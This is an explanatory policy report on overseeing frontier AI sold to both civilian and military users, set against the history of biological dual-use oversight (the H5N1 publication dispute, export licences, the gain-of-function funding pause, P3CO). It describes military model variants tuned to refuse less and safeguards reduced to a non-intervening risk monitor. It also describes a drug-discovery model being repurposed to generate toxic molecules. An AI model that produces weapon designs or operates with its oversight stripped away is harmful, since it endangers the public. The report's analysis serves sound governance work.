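# Governing frontier AI research when commercial and military users share the same models

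## How one AI model serves civilian and military customers, and what dual-use oversight means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Developers sell these models, or close variants, to the public, businesses and armed forces. In July 2025 four American companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed agreements to build military prototypes for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. By September 2026 the Pentagon was running commercial frontier models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal for its staff (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

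Oversight of the research behind these models is new compared with oversight in the life sciences. Since the early 2000s, governments, universities and journals have tried to supervise biological research that can help both cure and cause disease, using review boards, limits on publication and conditions on public funding. Whether those methods would work on AI companies with defense customers depends partly on how a model reaches its customers and what people mean by "dual use".

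### From one set of weights to several products

A company makes a model by running a very large body of data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers are good enough. For most purposes, the weights are the model. Anyone with a copy of them and the necessary hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further. A company that serves both a hospital and an air force has no reason to repeat the long first training run for each customer, so it copies the weights and changes the steps that follow.

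A developer can change a model's weights by training it further on examples of the desired answers. This can teach the model the vocabulary of a trade or change how often it refuses requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, but a military customer may want a version that will. Anthropic announced a military-tuned version of its model Claude in June 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the Claude Gov models refuse less when given classified material, and handle intelligence documents and certain languages better. Anthropic put them through the same safety tests as its other models.

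System settings are easier to change. They include standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and the tools it may use, such as web search or a mailbox. These settings can affect how useful a model is. One US official told Vincent that they could do in twenty minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, since GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or put a model inside an inbox.

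Three layers surround the model. The first is filters, separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out, and can block either. The second is the usage policy, the supplier's rules on what customers may do. The third is the network the model runs on. If that network is classified, the model's maker may be unable to monitor that copy at all.

The most detailed public comparison of civilian and military versions of a model comes from a lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon barred its products in a dispute over contract terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Commercial Claude has three protections: training that makes it follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage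 policy. In Claude Gov, the real-time safeguards are reduced to a monitor that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot stop anything. The military usage policy was also looser. It permitted offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions.

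Once the Pentagon or a contractor has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot view it, alter it or shut it down, and the copy does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement rather than patch it as a software firm patches a program. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the models stay in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the filters, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. If this works as described, OpenAI keeps some control over a military deployment after delivery. But this is the company's own account, and the public cannot check what happens on a classified network.

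Civilian and military versions of a model have the same underlying abilities if they share the same weights, though almost everything around the weights can differ. A filter, for example, can block an answer without removing the model's ability to produce it. Further training does change the weights, but a military-tuned version still starts from the commercial model's abilities and is likely to inherit many of its faults. Overseers can therefore learn a good deal about the military version by testing what the civilian version can do, but they may learn almost nothing about it by testing the civilian version's safeguards.

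The divide between model versions does not always match the divide between military and civilian users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounted that in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, was using the commercial Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts, and that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A usage policy also binds only the customers who get access through a channel it covers. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* relays accounts from OpenAI employees that the Pentagon used the company's models through Microsoft's cloud service, under different policies, while OpenAI's own terms forbade military use.

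### Two meanings of "dual use"

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "dual use" that are easy to confuse. A technology is dual use in the civil-military sense if it serves both civilian and military purposes, and in the misuse sense if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, whoever the user is.

Help with office paperwork is dual use only in the sense that it has both civilian and military uses, since it has little potential for harm. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT Mil, which OpenAI added to GenAI.mil in August 2026, supports planning, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. An insurance company wants the same help from the commercial product.

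Dual use can also mean misuse alone, as in a case from drug discovery. Researchers at an American pharmaceutical company had built AI models that predict how toxic a molecule is, so that they could avoid toxic ones. For a talk at a security conference, they reversed the goal. In under six hours the system generated 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX, as Sam Weiss Evans recounts in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. International law forbids chemical weapons to armies as well as to terrorists, so the harmful use is misuse by anyone rather than a second, military market for the product.

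Finding flaws in software is a dual-use skill. It lets a company repair its own code, a military unit break into an enemy's network, and a criminal break into a bank.

Official definitions do not always separate the meanings of "dual use". The US export regulations that Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote group terrorism, military uses and weapons of mass destruction together, as opposed to civil uses. In a policy on risky biological research, the United States Government (2024) warned that its term "dual use" did not indicate which regulations govern exports.

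The two meanings call for different oversight. When a technology has both civilian and military customers, overseers have to ask who is buying it and what the law and the contract allow them to do with it. When the concern is misuse, they have to ask how much damage anyone could do with it, and how easily. Life-sciences oversight developed to address misuse, so it offers little guidance on whether an army should have a chatbot. A ban on military sales, meanwhile, would not reduce the danger of misuse by ordinary subscribers.

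The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) contrasts AI with satellite navigation, which began as a defense project and moved into civilian life. Most advances in AI happen in commercial companies, and armed forces adapt them. A government that wants to oversee AI research where it is done can no longer assume that it owns or funds the organizations doing it.

### Three terms from the life sciences

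The misuse sense of dual use covers nearly everything if read literally. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which is involved in at least half of knife crimes, although it would be strange to hold the maker responsible. They suggest a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as the threshold.

Dual-use research of concern, or DURC, is the life sciences' version of such a threshold. It means research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious, widespread harm; the 2024 policy speaks of misapplication with no modification, or only a minor one. The concept outlived that policy, which the government replaced in July 2026, as ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) records. (ASPR is the preparedness office of the US health department.)

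Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, and the dispute is about the part that makes pathogens more dangerous. The United States Government (2026) identifies that part by seven outcomes, including easier transmission, resistance to treatment and a changed range of hosts, and only includes work that could have significant negative consequences for society.

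An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The list of 40,000 molecules is an example because a reader would no longer have to work out which substances to try, though they would still have to make them.

Evans thinks thresholds of this kind are a mistake. In his view, all research is dual use, and oversight built on lists of known dangers concentrates its resources on those dangers while new threats emerge in fields nobody is watching. The drug-discovery case supports him, since the researchers had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola but had never considered that their models could design weapons. But a review committee has limited time, so even if all research is of concern, it has to decide what to read first. In doing so it will set a threshold of its own, probably without writing it down.

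### Where oversight can act

US oversight of risky biological research is a patchwork. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists regulations on dangerous agents, guidance for laboratories and guidance for funding agencies, some of which apply only to federally funded work. These measures apply at four points during a project.

| Point of oversight | Form in the life sciences | Nearest AI counterpart |
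|---|---|---|
| Funding | Conditions on federal grants; federal review of risky proposals | Terms in government contracts |
| Conduct of the work | Committees inside institutions; safety plans; a duty to halt work that turns dangerous | Company safety tests; outside assessors; security around the weights |
| Publication | Extra review of manuscripts by journals; restricted details | Withheld findings; staged release, to selected users first |
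| Use | Rules on possessing and transferring dangerous agents; export controls | Usage policies, filters, refusals and monitoring of users |

Funding is the weakest match among these counterparts. An agency that pays for virus research can make caution a condition of the grant. A defense ministry that buys AI is a customer, and it may use its money to ask for fewer restrictions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered in January 2026 that every department contract for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use". AI companies also have investors and millions of other customers, so they can turn down conditions they dislike.

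A company that publishes an AI model's weights gives people the model itself and cannot take it back. A biology paper can describe how to make something dangerous, but the reader still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. Selling access through the cloud falls between publishing a model and withholding it, because the company can watch its users and cut them off.

Controls in the life sciences can also address risks from AI. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking US lawmakers to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). They worried that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. DNA suppliers would screen the orders, so the control would work regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer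 had consulted.

### Why AI "research" is hard to mark off

In biology, the stages of research are mostly separate, so an overseer can check each one. The proposal is a document, the experiment happens in a lab, the altered virus is stored in a freezer, and the paper goes to a journal. Any resulting vaccine comes later and from somewhere else.

With a frontier model, the steps from research to product overlap because they all involve the same weights. A training run produces the weights, staff test them to learn what they can do, and the product is access to them. If staff find that the model can plan a break-in to a computer network, that ability is a property of the weights, so any user with enough access can discover it too.

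In defense contracts, testing can be part of what the customer buys. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the document was a draft and that the final contract omits its phrase about "minimal refusal rates", but the heading on testing reappears in a later agreement of February 27, 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) shows that the agreements of July 2025 also provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" on military problems. Under such terms, one customer's use of a model can influence the next round of development.

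The United States Government's 2026 policy on biological research does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of novel biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The restrictions apply when someone proposes to make the agent. With an AI model that can break into networks, there is no later step of making something physical at which similar restrictions could apply.

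An older boundary, set by a 1985 presidential directive called NSDD-189, also fits frontier AI poorly. Under the directive, "fundamental research" should be free of security oversight unless the government classifies it. That arrangement was between the government and academic science, which publishes its results. But a frontier company may keep its methods secret for commercial reasons, sell the resulting model to the public and install a variant on a classified network.

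Grinbaum and Adomaitis tried to apply the concept of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to AI by rewriting the seven categories of experiment drawn up by the NSABB, the US advisory board on biosecurity. For example, they replaced the category for experiments that would defeat a vaccine with one for language models that outpace countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking programs. They conclude that all powerful generative AI research belongs under DURC. That may describe the risk correctly, but it doesn't help a review committee choose what to examine, because it covers the main business of every frontier company. Narrower triggers also have problems. Reviewing every training run would include each replacement model that a company trains for an existing customer, however small the improvement, while reviewing models only at release would miss whatever the company does with them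 before then.

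## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: a review board advises on publication

In 2004 a US National Research Council committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report on research that could help someone make a biological weapon. The committee singled out seven kinds of experiment, which Enemark (2017) lists in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*: showing how to make a vaccine ineffective, making a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics, making it more virulent, making it spread more easily, changing which species it infects, helping it evade diagnosis or detection, and turning a biological agent into a weapon.

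Several papers had already caused alarm. In 2001 researchers working on pest control altered the mousepox virus and found, to their surprise, that the mousepox vaccine no longer protected mice. Other scientists feared that the same change might work in smallpox. A year later a team funded by the US Defense Department reported in Science that it had built live polio virus from genetic material bought over the internet. A congressman accused the journal of publishing a blueprint for terrorists.

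Such papers fell outside the areas the government had traditionally controlled through classification and export rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to help it judge whether research it paid for posed a threat. The board's voting members are experts in biology, law, security and other fields, and officials from the funding agencies are non-voting members. The board advises the health secretary and other officials but cannot order a scientist to change a paper or a journal to reject one.

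This hardly mattered at first. In 2005 the government asked the new board about two papers on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed around 50 million people. The board agreed that the papers should be published, and they were. In 2007 it proposed that researchers and their institutions check their own projects for dual-use risks. Successive administrations had still given no official response by late 2011, according to *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* By then the board had two new flu papers to review.

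### Two papers and two rounds of advice

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that began infecting people in China in 1997. It rarely spreads between people. By February 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The true death rate is probably much lower, since these figures leave out unconfirmed infections.

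The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several groups to find out whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between people. Two of the groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The ferrets that caught these viruses through the air did not die, but before this work nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread this way among mammals.

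Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the NSABB had seen it. His group explained in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission (2012)* that it had chosen to describe the data there, though not in complete detail. He then submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature. NIH had funded both projects but learned that the results were dual use only when the manuscripts went to the journals.

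Fouchier knew about the security debate. He had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, adopted in 2007, and believed his experiments complied with it. Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, discusses this in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). In his view, a code can make scientists think about misuse but cannot settle whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

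NIH asked the NSABB for advice in October 2011. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the public health benefits and their safety measures. The members called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The health department passed the advice on to the authors and editors, told them it was not binding, and began looking for a way to give the omitted details to people who needed them.

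On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on trying to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experimenting with strains that were already more transmissible. US agencies that did or funded such research joined the pause. The moratorium lasted about a year, until 40 leading flu researchers declared it over in January 2013. In 2014, the US government paused funding for such research.

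In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including some who had been directly involved in the research or its oversight. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. They preferred full publication after a safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public.

The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts, and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's methods, data and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the viruses in the manuscripts did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses probably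 had both properties, and that his paper could help someone do harm in the near term. The two sides disagreed about the biology as well as about how much risk to accept. Even the majority wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus with both properties.

It is hard to tell what changed the board's mind. The researchers had clarified their results, and board members had seen unpublished data on the spread of H5N1 and heard a classified briefing. Members also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. The board did not say how much weight it gave each of these. One dissenter complained to NIH that the review process was flawed, which NIH disputed. Because some of the evidence was secret, outsiders could not check whether the science justified the reversal or whether the board had given up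 on redaction for practical reasons.

The health secretary and the NIH director endorsed the new advice on April 20, and both journals, which had delayed publication voluntarily, published the papers that year. Nature's editors had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favored full publication. They announced that they would not consider redacting key details or restricting access to a paper in future.

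### The Dutch export license

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. The American debate surprised the government, and officials saw an export license as the only tool they had, according to slides on the website of UNODA (2021), the United Nations' disarmament office. European Union rules require a license to send certain technology outside the Union, and the list of controlled items includes highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses. The government treated the manuscript as technology and sending it to Science, an American journal, as an export.

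The EU rules use "dual use" in the civil-military sense, but the government was using them to prevent misuse by anyone, including terrorists, because it had no law designed for that purpose.

The government had to act before Fouchier formally submitted his revised manuscript to *Science*, because the journal would then have a First Amendment right to publish it, as he pointed out in NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). He first planned to submit it without an export license, although a ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. After officials held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts in The Hague, he applied for the license under protest. The government granted it on April 27, 2012.

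Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to establish whether Fouchier had needed a license at all. His lawyer relied on two exemptions, for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. A district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. It found that the study went beyond known methods, and took the journal Science's interest as a sign that the findings were new. It also found that the work was not basic research, because making an airborne H5N1 virus was a practical goal. The court added that individual researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because states had a duty under a UN Security Council resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

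In mid-2015 (published accounts give three different dates), an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Fouchier had received his license, so he had suffered no damage and no longer had a legal interest in the case. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a license.

Van der Bruggen said the common view after the appeal was that researchers still had to ask for a license, and that those who objected should go to court before applying rather than after. He added that a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally need a license, even though readers around the world could have it within minutes.

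The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. According to Arms Control Law, the Academy objected that dual use involves more than exports and that neither office is independent, because both belong to the government.

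### Why redaction failed

The review came too late. By October 2011 the altered viruses were in laboratory freezers, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and the journals had sent the manuscripts to peer reviewers. The methods were already in wide use, so participants at the WHO meeting thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the removed details. Redaction might still have slowed an amateur. The NSABB itself said that institutions and funders should identify such problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready.

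There was also no way to share the details only with those who needed them. Someone would have had to decide which researchers qualified, store the information, deliver it securely across borders and punish anyone who passed it on. The health department looked into such a system and gave up on it for these papers. Limiting access could also have damaged a 2011 international agreement under which countries share flu virus samples and expect to share in the benefits of the research. If laboratories abroad used a country's samples and then withheld the results, that country might stop sending samples.

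The government's formal powers were poorly suited to the job. The health department had no authority over journals, and an earlier attempt to persuade a journal not to publish had failed. That left classification and export control. Classification is the only restriction NSDD-189 allows on fundamental research, but it would have shut out many of the health workers and scientists the NSABB wanted to reach. Fouchier's laboratory was also in another country.

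American export rules exempt fundamental research, but only if the researchers normally publish it and the government does not require a security review before publication. If a funding agency made such a review a condition of a grant, the research would lose the exemption. Foreign members of the research team might then need licenses to take part, as the Congressional Research Service explained. Export controls would also have applied if the details had been kept out of the published papers. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an analysis of a later dispute over horsepox, they would have cut off international public health partners from the H5N1 information, including some of the people for whom the government was trying to create special access.

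Enemark proposes an option between censorship and full publication. A scientist would give the government a list of recipients, and the government would license the scientist to share the findings only with them. The government would also send the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse it of hiding weapons research. This could keep the details from terrorists, at least for a while. But any member state secretly developing biological weapons would also receive the findings.

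AI companies can avoid part of this problem by giving selected users access through the cloud. But a written account of how to bypass a model's safeguards is as easy to pass on as laboratory instructions, so a company that wants to share such an account with only a few people faces much the same difficulty as the NSABB.

### The arguments over publication

Supporters of publication thought it would help health officials watch for a pandemic. Each genetic change that Fouchier's group identified had already appeared separately in wild H5N1 viruses, so finding them together could be a warning. Scientists could also test vaccines and drugs against the altered viruses in advance, which Fouchier argued could save months if a pandemic came. Publishing the methods would let other laboratories check the findings, which they could not do from a redacted paper.

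The six dissenters on the NSABB doubted that these benefits would come soon. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and officials who concentrated on the published genetic changes could miss more important ones. Surveillance at the time was also too weak to spot a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, had said much the same about surveillance and thought the available vaccines and drugs were not good enough either. Kawaoka suggested that officials watch for dangerous traits instead of a fixed list of genetic changes, though this would also require better surveillance.

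Opponents feared accidents as well as attacks. Fouchier's laboratory had strict safety measures, but publication could lead others to repeat the work in less safe laboratories. Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, warned against giving "bad guys a road map". Fouchier and two colleagues replied that such people did not need their paper, because the methods for making similar viruses were already public. Enemark finds this unconvincing, since gathering scattered information into one clear account takes time and skill that readers of a paper no longer need. He accepts, though, that instructions alone may not be enough. Research on weapons programs suggests that success also depends on organization and management, which are hard to pass on in writing.

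It was uncertain how dangerous the viruses were. Enemark points out that if they were less dangerous to people than scientists first feared, the risk of publishing was lower, but so was the benefit of preparing for them. He also argues that nobody had reliable figures for the risk or the benefit, or a common scale for comparing public health with national security. The board's members therefore had to rely on judgment, and they split twelve to six on Fouchier's paper.

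The strongest argument for publishing may be that the alternative was unworkable. The board's original plan was to redact the papers and share the details with the people who needed them, but no one had a way to do that. Redaction alone would have hindered health researchers much as full secrecy would, while offering limited protection against a capable attacker.

The dispute led the US government to start reviewing research at an earlier stage. On March 29, 2012, as the NSABB was meeting, the government released a policy that required agencies to screen the life-sciences research they funded or carried out. It covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. If an agency found dual-use research of concern, it was to agree on safeguards with the researchers. If those were not enough, the agency could classify the work, withdraw its money or ask the researchers to redact their papers.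 NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed agents and toxins and found ten of concern, seven of them on influenza. The policy applied only to government-supported work and would probably not have covered the mousepox experiment, since mousepox was not on the list.

Some virologists think later restrictions have gone too far. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues that cautious oversight and public hostility have discouraged research on altered viruses, and that scientists need this research to judge how close the H5N1 now circulating in animals is to causing a pandemic.

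### What reaches preprint servers now

Researchers can now make a paper public on a preprint server before any journal has considered it. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure how much dual-use material becomes public this way. Its dataset contains 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology.

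The researchers first searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. This left 2,361 papers, or 4.5% of those searched. They then gave the 1,000 most recent to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which scored each title and abstract three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned DURC and three concerned pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers devised the other five, which concerned technical details such as production methods. They flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

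They flagged 232 papers, of which 114 met the threshold for DURC, 142 for enhanced pandemic pathogens and 53 for technical detail, with some meeting more than one. The 232 make up 23.2% of the 1,000 papers that the model scored, but all of those had already passed the keyword search. If the rest of the 2,361 papers that passed the search had been flagged at the same rate, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1% of the whole collection. The total for DURC would be about 270, or 0.5%. These figures are rough because the 1,000 papers were the newest ones rather than a random sample.

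A flag is also weak evidence of danger. Under the scoring rules, a paper could receive a 3 for clear contextual evidence, even if its authors had not reported a dangerous result. One example that the researchers gave the model was a study comparing how H5N1 strains from a human, a cow and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. The example answer gave the study a 3 for enhancing a pathogen because the comparison "implies adaptation potential". That score would be enough for a flag, even though comparing existing strains is very different from making one more dangerous.

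The researchers tested the model on 500 bioRxiv papers that had not passed the keyword search and 500 preprints from a server mainly outside biology. It gave both groups very low scores, so it could at least distinguish likely candidates from unrelated work. It was less consistent when it scored the same paper more than once. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached the standard for reliable ones. The names of several DURC categories also differ between the definitions and the reliability results, so it is unclear what some of those results refer to.

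No group of human experts checked the flags on a large scale. The model also lacked the full papers, whose methods sections would normally contain the most useful instructions. So the study may have flagged many harmless papers while missing dangerous details in others. It supports the claim that research related to the official categories of concern appears openly on bioRxiv, but it cannot show how many of the papers would help someone cause harm.

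Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers add a box for authors to declare research of concern, and that funders ask for a short self-assessment with applications for high-risk work. Journals could also keep abstracts open and limit detailed methods to verified researchers, which would require a controlled-access system like the one the US government failed to create in 2012. The declaration box would be much easier to introduce, but it depends on authors recognizing the risk in their own work. Even Fouchier, who had advised on a biosecurity code, believed that his experiments complied with it.

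## The gain-of-function funding pause and the review that replaced it, 2014 to 2024

Two years after journals published the bird flu papers, accidents in the US government's laboratories prompted new limits on the research it would fund. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed, and may have exposed many workers. A month later, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but they led officials to reconsider whether experiments that make viruses more dangerous were worth the risk.

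### The pause

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated to" make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014).

The pause covered every influenza virus, including mild strains. It excluded computer modeling, work on isolated genes and most testing of natural viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). Researchers on government contracts had to stop, while those who already held grants were only asked to. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

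NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. The final count was 21, and ten of those projects later received exemptions, five for flu and five for MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017). By mid-December 2014, NIH had already let the five MERS projects and two of the flu projects resume, the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP reported in *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014).

Officials expected to have a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. The NSABB reported in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. It recommended an extra review before funding experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly likely to cause serious disease. It also asked the government to consider overseeing such work regardless of who paid for it. The health department introduced the funding review on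 December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

### A second review before funding

The new policy became known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". The health department (HHS) set out its definitions in *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). A potential pandemic pathogen must be both likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people, and likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death. An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent.

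Natural pathogens never count as enhanced, however dangerous they are. The framework also excludes pathogens that researchers modify for surveillance or vaccine work, such as fast-growing strains used to make vaccines.

A proposal first went through the ordinary scientific review for grants. If the funding agency wanted to support it, the agency had to judge whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. If so, it referred the proposal to a panel in the health department, whose members were supposed to cover fields including biosafety, security, law and ethics.

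The panel applied eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
4. No safer method could answer the same question equally well.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
6. The researchers will communicate the results responsibly.
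7. The type of funding allows continuing oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

If a proposal failed any of the criteria, the panel had to advise against funding. The panel could also ask for changes to the experiments or for extra safeguards. Its advice was not binding. According to GAO, the National Security Council had decided that only the agency awarding the money could refuse a grant or attach conditions. In the two cases where NIH funded the work after the panel's review, GAO found that the grant conditions matched the panel's advice.

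The sixth criterion did not settle the 2012 dispute over publication, because the framework did not define responsible communication. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) noted in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* that NIH expects open publication and that journals may require authors to share their materials. Like critics in 2012, they feared that less safe laboratories would repeat the work, and they proposed a presumption against sharing enhanced pathogens or the materials for making them.

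### Why the panel reviewed so few projects

By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three influenza proposals. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and that the pause had interrupted. NIH accepted the panel's advice on both. The panel found the third acceptable with more safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

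By July 2025 the total had reached four projects, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Researchers changed three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. This conflicts with a common criticism, repeated in Britschgi's *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), that the panel let almost everything through unmodified.

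The low number has several explanations. The panel could not choose its own cases, and every referral up to September 2022 came from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The CDC and FDA said they had not funded research of this kind. The definition was also narrow, covering only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

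Some researchers may have avoided the panel by dropping their riskiest experiments. When a NIAID committee found that a proposal needed the extra review, the researchers could proceed to that review, change or remove the work that required it, or submit a new proposal. A policy that persuaded researchers to choose safer experiments would also produce few reviews. Without figures on how many proposals were changed at that stage, the count of four is not enough to judge how well the policy worked.

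### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses related to SARS would start infecting people. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. It included building chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses.

NIH twice decided that the rules on gain-of-function research did not apply. The first decision came in 2016, during the funding pause. NIH staff referred EcoHealth's proposed chimera experiments to an internal committee, and both concluded that the pause did not cover them, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know based on NIH emails.

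Under the 2017 framework, NIH did not refer the grant to the department panel. Its officials told GAO that nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect humans, so the viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in people.

The first reason fits poorly with the framework's wording. The framework defines an enhanced pathogen by what an experiment produces, but NIH based its answer on the viruses that the researchers started with. Studies published in 2013 and 2015 had already found that some bat viruses could infect human cells. Infecting cells in a dish is far from spreading between people, so NIH could reasonably doubt that the chimeras would cause a pandemic. But it also treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to review a grant whose purpose was to learn which bat viruses might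 infect people. On that reading, the extra review was less likely to apply to viruses that scientists knew less about.

NIH's second reason depended on a forecast, and NIH had taken a precaution in case it was wrong. After EcoHealth reported that it had built SARS-like chimeras, NIH added a grant condition requiring work to stop on any chimera that grew faster than its parent strain by more than a set amount. Officials chose growth as a warning sign because they had little data on how virulent or transmissible the new viruses were. The condition relied on measurements taken during the work, and an AI developer could do something similar by testing a model at intervals during training and stopping if it passes an agreed level of ability.

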